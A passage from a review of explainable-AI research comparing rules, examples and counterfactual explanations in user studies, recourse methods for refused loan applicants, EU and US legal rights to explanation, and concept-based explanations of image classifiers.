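van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, ran two experiments with a fictitious system that advises people with type 1 diabetes to take a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual. Each experiment had 45 participants in three groups, who saw rules, examples or no explanation. The participants didn't have diabetes and imagined themselves as patients.

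The system used six facts about a situation, such as hours of sleep, planned exercise and temperature. Each had a threshold; for instance, less than six hours of sleep called for a higher dose. Every situation listed three facts. The rule-based explanation gave the threshold for the fact that decided the advice. The example-based explanation described two similar past situations, one in which the same advice had proved correct and one in which the alternative had. The researchers wrote both kinds of explanation themselves.

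In the first experiment, participants studied 18 situations with the system's advice. Then, for each of 30 new situations, they predicted the advice and named the fact that would decide it. People who had seen rules named the decisive fact more often than people who had seen examples or no explanation (p < 0.001, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect). People who had seen examples did no better at this than people who had seen no explanation (p = 0.796). But the three groups didn't differ significantly in predicting the advice (p = 0.264).

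The rule group also rated their own understanding of the system higher than the group without explanations did. Across all participants, however, these ratings were almost unrelated to how well people predicted the system's advice (correlation −0.007).

The second experiment, with 45 new people, tested decisions. This time the system's advice was correct only two times in three because some of its thresholds were wrong. For example, it recommended a higher dose above 31 degrees, when the correct threshold was 26. Participants learned from feedback on 18 decisions and then made 30 more without it. Those given rules or examples followed the advice more often than those given no explanation (p = 0.049 for rules, p < 0.001 for examples). The result for rules depends on leaving out one participant, who had followed the advice only a third of the time. Neither kind of explanation significantly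 increased the number of correct decisions (p = 0.192).

A rule alone could hardly have been enough for this task. "Above 31 degrees, take a higher dose" accurately describes the system, but it doesn't show that the threshold should be 26. To do better than the system, participants had to combine the rule with what they had learned from feedback about the system's mistakes.

Participants also saw only one rule at a time, the threshold behind a single piece of advice, so they had to collect and remember all six to know how the system worked. In discussions afterwards, most people who had received explanations said it was hard to apply them to new situations. Several wanted to know why a rule held, which is the kind of rationale that Clancey found missing from MYCIN.

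The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that rules and examples work equally well, because an experiment with only 15 people in each group is likely to detect only very large differences, of about one standard deviation. Van der Waa and colleagues add that the examples might have worked better with a longer learning stage, since it takes time to infer a threshold from past cases.

### Fat in meals

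Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, found a clearer advantage for examples. Their participants judged from 24 photographs of meals whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients on each plate. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each photograph, and a quarter of its recommendations were wrong.

The AI gave two kinds of explanation. The "inductive" explanation showed four photographs of meals with known fat content that the AI had classed as similar. The "deductive" explanation listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. Sixty-five people saw both kinds, one in each half of the session. Another 19 saw recommendations without explanations, and 18 had no help from the AI.

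People without the AI were right 46% of the time. Recommendations alone raised this to 68%, and recommendations with explanations to 74%. The two kinds of explanation did equally well overall but differed when the AI was wrong.

| Correct answers | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| AI's recommendation was right | 78% | 81% |
| AI's recommendation was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Only the difference in the second row is significant (p = 0.01). In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Anyone who compares the photographs can see that the meals are different.

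With the AI wrong a quarter of the time, the figures in the table give an overall accuracy of about 74% for similar meals and 73% for ingredients. If the same figures held for a more accurate AI, the two explanations would lead to equal accuracy when the AI was wrong one time in six. This estimate is rough, because the three-point difference in the first row could easily be chance. But it shows why the usefulness of an explanation that exposes errors depends on how often the AI makes them.

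When asked to choose between the two versions of the AI, 63% of participants preferred the one that listed ingredients and 65% trusted it more, even though its explanations helped them less.

The preference reversed in a separate experiment with 183 people, who saw the true fat content and had to predict what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time with either explanation, but 62% preferred the AI that showed similar meals. Participants also found the ingredient lists more demanding. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who have to predict the AI's decision must study its explanations, so they prefer the easier kind. People who only judge the meal can skip a demanding explanation and accept the recommendation.

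The study is weaker evidence about rules than the word "deductive" suggests, because its deductive explanations only listed recognised features, such as "avocado, bacon". A rule would say what those features imply, for example "if the plate contains avocado and bacon, then at least 30% of its nutrients are fat". Participants had to supply that step from their own knowledge of food. The experiment therefore compared similar cases with lists of features, and a real rule might have done better or worse than a list.

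### Loans: neighbours, anchors and counterfactuals

More recent work has used explanations generated by working methods. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to accept or reject loan applications. Participants had no AI, an AI without explanations, or an AI with one of four kinds of explanation: the three nearest training cases, a rule from Anchors with its precision and coverage, three counterfactuals from DiCE, or a score for each feature's contribution.

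After eight practice applications with feedback, each participant decided eight more. No type of explanation improved accuracy significantly at the study's strict threshold of p < 0.01. Counterfactuals came closest (p = 0.0149), with the odds of a correct decision about 50% higher, and feature scores came next (p = 0.0349). Rules and nearest cases showed no comparable effect.

The nearest cases and the counterfactuals looked almost the same on screen, with three rows of applicant details and the differences from the current applicant highlighted. They still had different effects, so a result for one kind of example may not apply to another. Participants also rated the counterfactuals harder to understand than the feature scores, although the counterfactuals came closer to improving their decisions.

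Whether the AI was right mattered far more than how it explained its advice. Cau and Spano deliberately chose eight applications so that the AI would be wrong on three. On the two where it was confident and correct, participants were right 85% and 90% of the time. When it confidently recommended approving a loan that should have been refused, only 15% rejected the advice. Across all eight applications, participants rejected some of the AI's good advice and accepted most of its bad advice, so they were right about 52% of the time, compared with 62.5% for someone who always followed the AI.

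*The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) also used loan decisions, and compared rules, counterfactuals and feature scores. Rules received the highest ratings for satisfaction and simplicity but did not significantly improve performance, while counterfactuals were particularly effective at improving it. Counterfactuals therefore had a modest advantage over rules for single predictions in both loan studies, though only the first also included similar past cases.

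### One changed house or a range of them

The comparisons so far changed several things at once. For example, a nearest case and an Anchors rule differ in both content and form. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) came closer to varying only the form in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, which compares a single counterfactual with a small counterfactual region.

In the study, 236 people recruited online estimated house prices in the Netherlands with the help of a random forest. Each person was in one of four groups, which saw no explanation, feature scores, a point counterfactual or an interval counterfactual, although the paper's abstract calls the design "within-subjects". Both counterfactual methods described changes to a house that would lower the model's estimate by 50,000. For a house with a living area of 110 square metres, the point version might give 90 square metres and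 the interval version 85 to 95.

In the first stage, participants saw 20 houses with the model's estimates and explanations, and guessed the true prices. The table shows how each group's error differed from that of the group without explanations. Negative numbers mean smaller errors. The units are roughly standard deviations of the error, after it was transformed to make its distribution more regular.

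| Explanation | Difference in error | p |
|---|---|---|
| Feature scores | −0.097 | 0.163 |
| Point counterfactual | −0.123 | 0.079 |
| Interval counterfactual | −0.164 | below 0.05 |

(The paper labels the last coefficient as belonging to feature scores, but the accompanying p value and text make clear that it is for intervals.)

Only intervals were significantly better than no explanation, but Röber and colleagues report no significant differences between the three kinds of explanation, and intervals outperformed points by only 0.041 of a standard deviation. One group can pass the threshold for significance and another narrowly miss it when they hardly differ. The results therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that intervals are clearly superior to the other explanations.

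In the second stage, participants saw 20 more houses without the model's estimate, and guessed both the true price and what the model would predict. After each guess, they saw the answers and the explanation. The groups did not differ significantly on either guess, even though the interval group had seen 40 explanations by the end of this stage and some participants had seen none.

The third stage tested trust by having participants choose between their own estimate and the model's for each of 30 houses. People in the interval group chose the model significantly more often than those without explanations (a coefficient of 3.989 in log-odds, p < 0.01). Taken literally, this multiplies the odds of choosing the model by about 54, but an effect this large may partly reflect people who chose the same way nearly every time. The other two explanations had no significant effect. When the researchers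 hid three of the ten features, the advantage of intervals disappeared too.

Trust in the model may explain the results of both the first and third stages. Participants in the first stage could see the model's estimate, so they could reduce their errors by staying close to it, whether or not they understood the explanation. If intervals made the model seem more trustworthy, they would improve these guesses without improving understanding. The second stage hid the estimate, so participants could not rely on it, and the advantage disappeared. Differences between men and women also fit this explanation, since men relied on the model less and made larger errors.

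Relying more on the model probably helped in this task, since people tended to make larger errors when they used their own estimates. But the experiment didn't vary the model's accuracy, so it can't show whether the interval group would have stopped relying on a bad model.

The intervals were also narrow, each covering at most a tenth of a feature's range. Together they formed a box around one changed house. A region from REASONX gives the user much more information because it extends to the boundary where the tree's answer changes. The small difference between points and intervals in this experiment therefore doesn't rule out a larger benefit from complete regions.

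### Whether a driver is over the limit

*An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation* (Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey, 2003) is the oldest of these comparisons. It tested a system that predicts blood-alcohol levels from similar drinkers, and case-based explanations scored significantly better than rule-based ones. Nugent and Cunningham (2005) say the finding supports the view that cases are more convincing than rules in some domains. They quote Leake's argument that users may not understand or accept a system's rules, whereas a real past case is compelling support for the conclusion.

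An explanation that convinces people is useful only when the conclusion is right. In the insulin experiment, examples led people to follow more of the advice, even though a third of it was wrong. The blood-alcohol result is therefore good evidence about persuasion but weak evidence about whether cases help people judge or predict the system.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) gives the results of a later experiment by Warren and colleagues, which tested learning on the same subject. People trained with counterfactuals were right on 63.6% of new cases, compared with 61.4% for those trained with causal explanations and 59.0% for a control group. The groups differed by only a few percentage points, and none of them learned from an explicit rule for the whole system.

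### When a rule makes people worse

Researchers who study learned logic programs test instead whether a rule found by a machine improves what people can do themselves. Michie called a system "ultra-strong" if its rules had this effect. In a study by Muggleton, Schmid and others, people classified new examples more accurately after seeing a machine-learned rule.

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, looked for cases in which rules do harm. They measure the effect of a rule as

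accuracy after studying examples with the rule − accuracy after studying the examples alone.

A positive result means the rule is beneficial, and a negative one means it is harmful. The formula comes close to measuring what a description adds to examples, although the rules in this work describe how to win a game, not how a classifier behaves.

The game has the same structure as noughts and crosses but a different layout. A player wins by holding three cells on one island or three pieces of the same resource. Participants saw a position and chose between two moves. Some also saw explanations in words and pictures, which the researchers generated from rules that a program had learned.

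The same winning move can be described in more than one way. Suppose a player wants a position from which they can win on their next turn, whatever the opponent does. One learned program searches for a move after which the opponent can't win at once and has no reply that would prevent the player's win. Another looks for a move that gives the player two pairs and leaves the opponent with none. In noughts and crosses, a pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty, and the opponent can block only one of the two pairs.

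The first description requires a player to imagine every reply and what could follow it. The second only requires counting pairs on the board. Ai and colleagues use the term "cognitive window" for the limits on how complicated a usable rule can be and how much a person can keep in mind while applying it. People who received rules within both limits performed significantly better than people who learned without rules, while rules outside the window made people perform significantly worse. Ai and colleagues conclude that only short rules that are simple to carry out can help.

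Adding true information can therefore reduce performance. Proved rules can have dozens of conditions, so they may well be harder to use than a few good examples. Similarly, in older work on chess endgames, experts had difficulty understanding decision trees that a program had learned, because the trees were too complex.

When people are deciding whether to accept advice, a rule can be too short as well as too long. Van der Waa and colleagues cite an experiment in which rules with too many factors led people to rely too much on the system, while rules with too few led them to rely on themselves. They also cite work by Lim and colleagues in which rules improved understanding most when they explained why the system had acted as it did, and less when they explained why it had not done something else.

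### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what participants already knew. The photographs of similar meals helped because almost anyone can tell churros from sweet potato fries. Few people can look at three loan applications and tell whether the model was right to treat them as similar, and participants in the 2025 loan study reported little experience approving loans. Cau and Spano also describe a 2023 stock-trading experiment with the opposite result from the meal study. When the AI was confident but wrong, people relied on it more when shown examples than when shown rules or feature scores. Examples probably help users notice errors only if they can judge the examples themselves, and may otherwise mainly reassure them.

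Users can't tell that a model is wrong just from a rule that describes it accurately. They also need some independent knowledge of the right answer. A doctor who reads a rule with a threshold of 31 degrees might know that 26 would be safer, but the participants in the insulin experiment had only the feedback from a few practice decisions. Rules may therefore be more useful to experts than these experiments suggest, but this is an untested guess.

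The results also depend on what is measured. Rules did best at helping people name a decisive fact, which is natural because the rule states it. Rules also tended to receive high ratings, but the insulin, meal and loan experiments all found that people's opinions of an explanation were a poor guide to how well they performed with it. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a review of 97 user studies, similarly found that explanations generally improved people's sense of understanding but had mixed effects on their understanding when researchers tested it.

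Some of the remaining differences come from how much effort people put into the explanations. People have to use an explanation to predict a model's answer, but they can make a decision without reading one. When Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to think aloud while judging meals, eight preferred the similar photographs, as people had in the prediction task. Most participants who made the same judgements silently had preferred the ingredient lists. Talking about the explanations may have made people think harder about them.

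Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, consider an ideal decision-maker who already knows how every combination of features relates to the outcome. They prove that an explanation computed only from the case's features and the model's prediction can't improve this person's decisions, because the person could work out everything in it from the same facts. An explanation can still help ordinary people by making information easier to find and use, so its value depends heavily on whether they make the effort to use it.

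Ordinary people also don't know how features relate to outcomes, but they can learn this from past cases. An earlier meal with a known fat content provides information about food as well as about the AI, while a rule extracted from a model describes only the model. Real cases therefore have an advantage when researchers score decisions against the true answer, which they wouldn't have if participants had to predict the model's output. A fair comparison would have to control for this advantage.

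The wording or layout of an explanation may matter less than its content. Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do*, had 213 people adjust the settings of a virtual egg cooker to get a soft-boiled egg. An optimisation program recommended settings and explained them with rules, a bar chart or ordinary text, all based on ranges for the settings worth adjusting. All three formats helped people succeed more often and in fewer attempts than without an explanation, and the choice of format made no difference.

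The egg cooker task also lets participants use a range directly, by keeping a setting between two values. In the insulin and loan experiments, people had to use a statement about the model to make a judgement about a patient or a borrower. On average, explanations haven't helped much with that kind of step. Guo and colleagues cite a recent meta-analysis which found that explanations did not significantly improve the quality of AI-assisted decisions.

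### Comparisons still to be made

None of these experiments gave one group a complete set of rules for a model and another group examples from it, then asked both to predict the model's answers. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) had a group with rules but none with examples. Its 340 participants predicted an AI's judgements of wines or mushrooms, and how changes to the inputs would affect those judgements, using a decision tree for the whole model, a set of feature weights, or both. Zhang and colleagues, whose house-price experiment compared ways of presenting similar cases, note that most user research on examples has focused on their intuitive appeal.

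The lender who requires income plus savings of at least 5 would provide a simple test. One group would read the rule, and another would see that the lender refuses (2, 2) and accepts (2, 3). Both would then predict the decisions for (5, 1) and (1, 3.5). The first group would surely do better, because the rule requires only addition and the two cases leave both answers open. A more interesting test would add conditions to the rule and cases to the examples. Nobody knows how long a rule can become before people predict the model better from a handful of cases, or whether they predict better with both than with either alone.

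There also appears to be no user study of REASONX, which State and colleagues have tested with computational measures and worked demonstrations. Besides checking whether people can read a finished rule, a user study should test whether they can ask the question they intend, whether they understand what a region covers when a case is only partly specified, and whether they trust an answer of "no solution" less when it comes from a surrogate.

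Background knowledge needs a separate experiment, which could test whether people notice what a constraint hides when they see a rule with and without it. How people read a rule with exceptions is also an open question. The loan study displayed the precision of each Anchors rule but didn't test whether participants treated 95% precision differently from a guarantee.

AI models might help researchers choose which of these experiments to run first. Kenny and colleagues gave 14 models adapted versions of five earlier human studies and checked whether they ranked the explanations in the same order as people had. The rankings often agreed, but the researchers warn that they can diverge when the differences between human groups are small. The differences between rules and examples have usually been small, so simulated participants would be especially unreliable for comparing them.

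## What can a refused applicant do with a point, a range or a rule?

The lender who requires income plus savings of at least 5 (in tens of thousands) could explain its refusal of the applicant with 2 of each in three ways:

- **A point:** "You would have got the loan with savings of 3."
- **A range:** "At your income, any savings of 3 or more would have got you the loan."
- **A rule:** "We lend when income plus savings is at least 5."

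The point, the range and the rule are all true of the model, and each offers recourse, meaning a change the applicant can make to get the loan. They differ in what else the applicant can do with them.

| | Point | Range | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan** | Aim for one target | Aim for a minimum, if income stays at 2 | Choose any mix of income and savings |
| **Contest** | Check the savings figure | Check the savings figure | Recalculate the whole decision |
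| **Compare with others** | Only with an identical applicant | With anyone whose income is 2 | With anyone |
| **What the lender discloses** | One accepted case | The boundary at one income | The whole model |

Suppose a clerk had typed the applicant's income as 2 when it was really 3. The applicant was entitled to the loan, but someone who knew only the point might spend a year saving another 10,000. With the rule, the applicant could add 3 and 2 and find the mistake. A friend with an income of 5 and savings of 1 could also use the rule to see that the lender had wrongly refused them. If the applicant's income fell to 1.5, savings of 3 would no longer be enough, and only the rule would give the new target of 3.5.

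### Why the nearest point is fragile

The nearest counterfactual leaves no margin for error, because it lies just across the model's boundary. An applicant who reaches savings of 2.95 instead of 3 is refused again. Retraining can also invalidate the advice, as a shift of about $23 did in State and colleagues' demonstration. A range at least shows the applicant which direction gives more margin.

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes several other ways such advice can fail. One is that people change features only by taking actions, and an action often changes several features at once. Suppose a lender adds income to years in the current job and requires a total of 8. An applicant with an income of 4 and three years in the job learns that an income of 5 would have been enough. The applicant moves to a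 job that pays 5, the years drop to zero, and the total falls from 7 to 5. The applicant would have got the loan by staying in the old job for another year, even without a raise. A range for income alone would have been just as misleading, because the applicant also needed to know that job length counted.

The nearest change may also not be the easiest one to make. To compare a year of employment with a sum of money, a program needs a common scale, which it usually takes from the spread of the training data. Barocas and colleagues imagine two lenders, one whose data equate a year with $5,000 and another whose data equate it with $10,000. If an applicant could qualify with either one more year of employment or another $8,000 of income, the first lender would recommend the extra year and the second would recommend the extra income, even if their lending rules were identical. Neither scale reflects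 how hard each change would be for this applicant, who may be about to change jobs for better health insurance.

An applicant who goes well past a target can also be refused, as in the capital-gain example. Barocas and colleagues describe a model that favours people with two to four years in their job but not those with five or more, so the range "two to four years" is safer advice than a single point.

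Loans come with different interest rates, so the change that would get an applicant an expensive loan may differ from the one that would get them a cheap loan. The lender chooses which change to describe, and Barocas and colleagues warn that it could choose the one that makes it the most money.

Two remedies would still give applicants a point but make it safer to rely on. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several different counterfactuals, so they can choose the one that suits them. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues have also argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the recommended change gets the loan even if the model has changed. A promise would protect applicants if the model is retrained, but not if they fall short of the recommended change or if a job change worsens another feature.

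### Recourse as rules for groups

An adviser or regulator may want to know what whole groups of refused applicants would have to change. *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020) presents AReS, a method that summarises recourse in rules. Each rule describes a subgroup and the change that would reverse the decision for its members, such as "if you are under 35 and have savings below 1, raise your savings to 3". *Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2024) explains that AReS chooses the subgroups and the changes together, aiming for a set of rules that is accurate, requires only small changes and covers as many people as possible. An auditor could use such a summary to check whether women need more savings than otherwise similar men to reverse a refusal.

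Bewley and colleagues criticise AReS for being slow and for dividing numerical features into arbitrary bands. Their own method, T-CREx, takes its thresholds from a surrogate tree:

1. It trains a decision tree to copy the model. Every node of the tree, including those partway down, describes a box-shaped region, and each box must contain a minimum share of the data, typically 2%.
2. It keeps the boxes in which the model gives the desired answer often enough, for example for 90% of the cases. If one such box lies inside another, it keeps only the larger.
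3. It cuts the input space into cells along the edges of the remaining boxes. Everyone in a cell would have to change the same features to reach a given box.
4. For each cell, it finds the box with the lowest cost, where cost = number of features to change − share of the data in the box.
5. It trains a second tree to merge neighbouring cells that have the same best box. Bewley and colleagues call the merged regions "metarules".

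The share of the data can't exceed 1, so it mostly breaks ties between boxes that require the same number of changes. After this preparation, explaining a decision only requires finding the applicant's metarule and reading off the box. The explanation separates what must change from what must stay the same, as in "change savings to at least 3, while keeping at least three years in your job". That would have warned the applicant who moved jobs against moving.

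Bewley and colleagues compared T-CREx with AReS, LORE and a method for random forests on nine data sets. When they required 99% accuracy, T-CREx's rules were the most accurate on eight of the nine. When they required 90%, its rules covered the largest share of people on all nine. T-CREx took less than five seconds to explain every test case in all the data sets, while AReS averaged nearly a minute for a single case in one of them. T-CREx doesn't take the size of a change into account, so raising savings by 100 counts the same as raising them by 50,000. Its regions were still closer to the original cases than those of AReS and LORE on seven data sets.

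The rules are less impressive as advice. On the Adult Income data, one rule applies to an unmarried 45-year-old without a degree who works 35 hours a week. The model would probably predict a high income if this person were married, had a bachelor's degree, was still between 40 and 51 years old and worked at most 40 hours. At 55, the same person would also have to work at least 41 hours. This is informative about the model, but marrying is not a reasonable way to change a prediction. On a diabetes data set, the most common rule required an age of 30 or less, and T-CREx gave it to several people who were older. Bewley and colleagues acknowledge that recourse needs constraints such as "age cannot fall", which their implementation can't enforce.

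### When no available change would help

Once a tool enforces such constraints, it may find that some applicants have no recourse at all. Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, write A(x) for the set of changes open to a person x, and define

Recourse(x) = {a in A(x) : f(x + a) = 1},

where f(x + a) = 1 means that the model gives the desired answer after the change a. If this set is empty, the person has a "fixed prediction". A region is "confined" if everyone in it has a fixed prediction, and "responsive" if everyone in it has recourse.

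Their method, ReVer, finds confined regions by looking for contradictions. Suppose the lender's applicants can't change their income and can't raise their savings above 3. For applicants with an income of at most 1, a loan would require all three of these conditions:

income + savings ≥ 5

income ≤ 1

savings ≤ 3

Adding the last two gives income + savings ≤ 4, which contradicts the first. This contradiction applies to everyone with an income of at most 1, including people who have never applied. Farkas' lemma guarantees that some weighted sum of linear inequalities produces a contradiction like this whenever the inequalities have no solution. ReVer searches for the weights and the largest box at the same time. In this example, the box could be extended to include every income below 2.

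REASONX can also prove that a profile has no solution, but its user has to propose the profile. ReVer finds such profiles itself, but it handles only linear models, while REASONX needs a decision tree.

A lender could instead check each applicant in its records and assume that a group is safe if every recorded applicant in it has recourse. Lawless and colleagues tested this shortcut on groups of people who share characteristics they can't change, such as age and gender.

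| Data set | Groups | Everyone has recourse | Everyone appears to have recourse, judging from the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit (HELOC) | 155 | 54.2% | 91.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 715 | 60.1% | 72.2% |
| Twitter bots | 20 | 25.0% | 40.0% |

For home-equity credit, the records were falsely reassuring about more than a third of the groups. ReVer took less than five seconds on average, but its results can be hard to summarise because each data set contained at least 100 confined boxes.

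Lawless and colleagues also examined a points system that Pennsylvania developed to predict reoffending, in which a score below 5 means low risk. They held age and gender fixed and let everything else vary, including criminal history. They found two groups that could never be rated low-risk, and give men aged 21 to 25 as an example. They needed only the published scoring rules, not anyone's records.

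If an applicant in a confined region knows that no change open to them would have helped, they can apply elsewhere or challenge the model instead of working towards a target they can't reach.

### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment, although the information she later received suggested that her credit was very good. An earlier ruling had established that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it, as the law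 firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The explanation must let people understand which of their data the system used, so that they can contest the decision. The Court added that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

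That last remark supports counterfactuals, and a range fits it better than a point because the range shows how far the data would have to vary. A point that mentioned only savings would probably fail, since the applicant wouldn't learn that the lender had also used income. The lender's one-line rule should pass easily, but a proved rule with 36 conditions might not be concise enough. The words "actually applied" are also a problem for surrogates, because their rules may not describe the procedure that produced this applicant's refusal.

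Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, gives affected people a separate right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when an organisation bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, so it can also cover decisions that a loan officer makes with a model's help. A factual rule would cover the main elements of an automated refusal. A counterfactual alone would be weaker, because it describes a different case. With either, the lender would still have to explain what the system contributed and what the loan officer did.

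Refused applicants probably can't rely on this right before December 2027. Under *Article 113*, as amended in July 2026, most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 isn't among the exceptions. But Article 86 depends on the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which are among them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date of those rules for the uses listed in Annex III. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) lists the assessment of loan applications among the delayed uses.

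Barocas and colleagues quote Regulation B, a US credit rule, as it stood in 2019, as requiring a lender to give the specific, actual reasons for a refusal and to leave out no principal reason. In practice, lenders give up to four reasons. A reason can be as brief as "length of residence", without stating whether the period was too long or too short. The official interpretation suggests finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of either all applicants or those who only just passed.

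A counterfactual can identify the wrong factor by this standard. Suppose applicants who only just pass average 3.5 in income and 1.6 in savings. The applicant with 2 of each is well below these averages on income and above them on savings, so the principal reason is income. Yet the point (2, 3) and the range both show a change only in savings. The rule includes both factors but doesn't show which one counted most against this applicant. Under Regulation B, the lender would therefore have to name income, whichever of the three messages it also sent.

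### Gaming, secrets and personal data

Lenders have reason to prefer giving the point, because applicants might game a published rule, for example by borrowing 10,000 from a relative for a week so that their savings appear to be 3. But an applicant who knows only the point can use the same trick, so publishing the rule mainly extends the opportunity to people who haven't applied yet. Lenders are better protected by using features that really affect repayment and checking that the savings are the applicant's own. The risk of gaming is a stronger reason to withhold the rule for a filter that blocks abusive posts, because the people most eager to learn that rule are those it is meant to stop.

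The rule also reveals the model, which may be a trade secret. A point can reveal the model too. Suppose the lender measures distance in a straight line, so that the nearest counterfactual to (2, 2) is (2.5, 2.5). The shortest route to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so an applicant who knows that the model is linear and how the lender measures distance can draw the whole boundary, income + savings = 5, from this one point. Other models require more points, but applicants can share theirs. Barocas and colleagues expect firms to resist offering many counterfactuals, or tools for exploring the model freely, because these could reveal the model.

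In Europe, a company can no longer refuse all explanation by claiming a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that the company must show the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. It rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access in such cases. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data. This matters most for explanations that use real cases, since showing a similar past applicant would reveal that person's income and debts. Rules are safer, but a tree's threshold can lie midway between two people's incomes, and a narrow rule may describe only one person. T-CREx requires each box to contain a minimum share of the data, which should reduce this risk, although Bewley and colleagues chose the minimum to make the advice realistic.

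Ranges and rules can protect an applicant's privacy better than a single target. To recommend the best single target, a lender would need to know about the applicant's health, family and career plans. Barocas and colleagues call this a paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on people's lives to respect their choices. With a rule, applicants can weigh those facts themselves and keep them private.

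Many people may still find one concrete target easier to use. Barocas and colleagues accept that an applicant who found the complete model overwhelming might reasonably prefer a counterfactual, and Bewley and colleagues cite user research in which too many options made explanations harder to understand. The house-price experiment showed little difference between a point and a narrow interval, but its participants weren't asked to plan a change. For a model as simple as this lender's, one message could combine a point, a range and a rule: "Aim for savings of 35,000. At your current income, 30,000 is enough, and every extra 1,000 you earn reduces the savings you need by 1,000."

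## Does the contrast carry over to images and language models?

"Income below 30,000" is easy to understand because the applicant knows what income is, but most people can't interpret a condition on pixel values. Language models pose a similar problem because they read tokens, which are words or parts of words, and their answers rarely depend on just one. Examples avoid this problem, but a description needs a vocabulary of concepts that someone has first connected to the model.

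### Borrowing a vocabulary from a knowledge base

One way to make the connection is to label a collection of inputs with concepts, run the classifier on them, and search for a rule that picks out the inputs that received a given answer. *Searching for explanations of black-box classifiers in the space of semantic queries* treats this as recovering a database query (the intension) from its results (the extension).

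Its worked example is a classifier that uses recordings of coughs to advise people whether to see a doctor. Medical experts have labelled five recordings.

| Patient | Experts' labels | Classifier's advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sore throat | No need |
| 2 | Shortness of breath | No need |
| 3 | Sore throat, shortness of breath | See a doctor |
| 4 | Sore throat, dry cough | See a doctor |
| 5 | Sore throat, loose cough | See a doctor |

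No label or pair of labels picks out exactly the last three patients. But a medical ontology adds that dry and loose coughs are both coughs, and that coughs and shortness of breath are both "lung findings". The search can then return one rule:

if sore throat and lung finding, then "see a doctor".

The rule has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1, where recall is the share of patients with this answer whom the rule retrieves. "Cough" alone has a precision of 1 but misses patient 3. "Sore throat" alone retrieves all three patients with this answer but also patient 1, so its precision is 0.75.

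The rule fits five recordings, but the classifier never receives the experts' labels. If every patient with a sore throat also had a short recording, "short recording and lung finding" would fit equally well. The same ambiguity arose between income and age in the bank's four records. A larger vocabulary makes it worse, because more queries can fit by coincidence.

A test with a planted bias gives better evidence. It used CLEVR-Hans3, a set of artificial images of geometric shapes. Images in the first class contain a large cube and a large cylinder, but the large cube was always gray in the training images. On test images without this restriction, the classifier recognised only 118 of the 750 images in the class. The search found a rule with three conditions, and the researchers then removed conditions to see which ones mattered.

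| Image contains | Assigned to class 1 | Assigned to another class |
|---|---|---|
| Large gray cube, large cylinder, large metal object | 83 | 0 |
| Large gray cube, large cylinder | 93 | 0 |
| Large cube of any colour, large cylinder, large metal object | 108 | 547 |

The colour was essential, but the metal object was not. The two-condition rule covers about three-quarters of the 125 images that the classifier put in this class. A user who saw only a few of those images could easily have missed the colour among everything else in them.

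Results on real photographs are harder to interpret. For a classifier with 365 kinds of scene, the researchers applied the search only to the 273 photographs that the classifier assigned to "desert road" or "desert sand". Among these, "contains an animal" predicted the answer "desert road" with a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.84. Heatmaps of the pixels that affected the answer supported the link, and the researchers suspect that mislabelled training images caused it. The rule helps to separate those two answers, but it doesn't show that the classifier assigns most photographs of animals to "desert road".

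### Naming what a neuron responds to

Concept induction applies the same kind of search to parts of a network. A program takes inputs that activate a neuron, inputs that don't, and a hierarchy of concepts, and looks for a logical expression that covers the first group and excludes the second. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues used about two million concepts from Wikipedia to label 64 neurons in a network that recognises ten kinds of scene (*On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, 2024).

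To test the label "cross walk" for one neuron, the researchers downloaded new photographs using the label as a search term. The neuron responded to 165 of the 186 photographs (88.7%), compared with 28.9% of photographs found with other labels. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of its own photographs activated the neuron, which is a lenient standard because it ignores how many other photographs did too. At these rates, if one photograph in ten showed a crossing, only about a quarter of the photographs that activated the neuron would show one.

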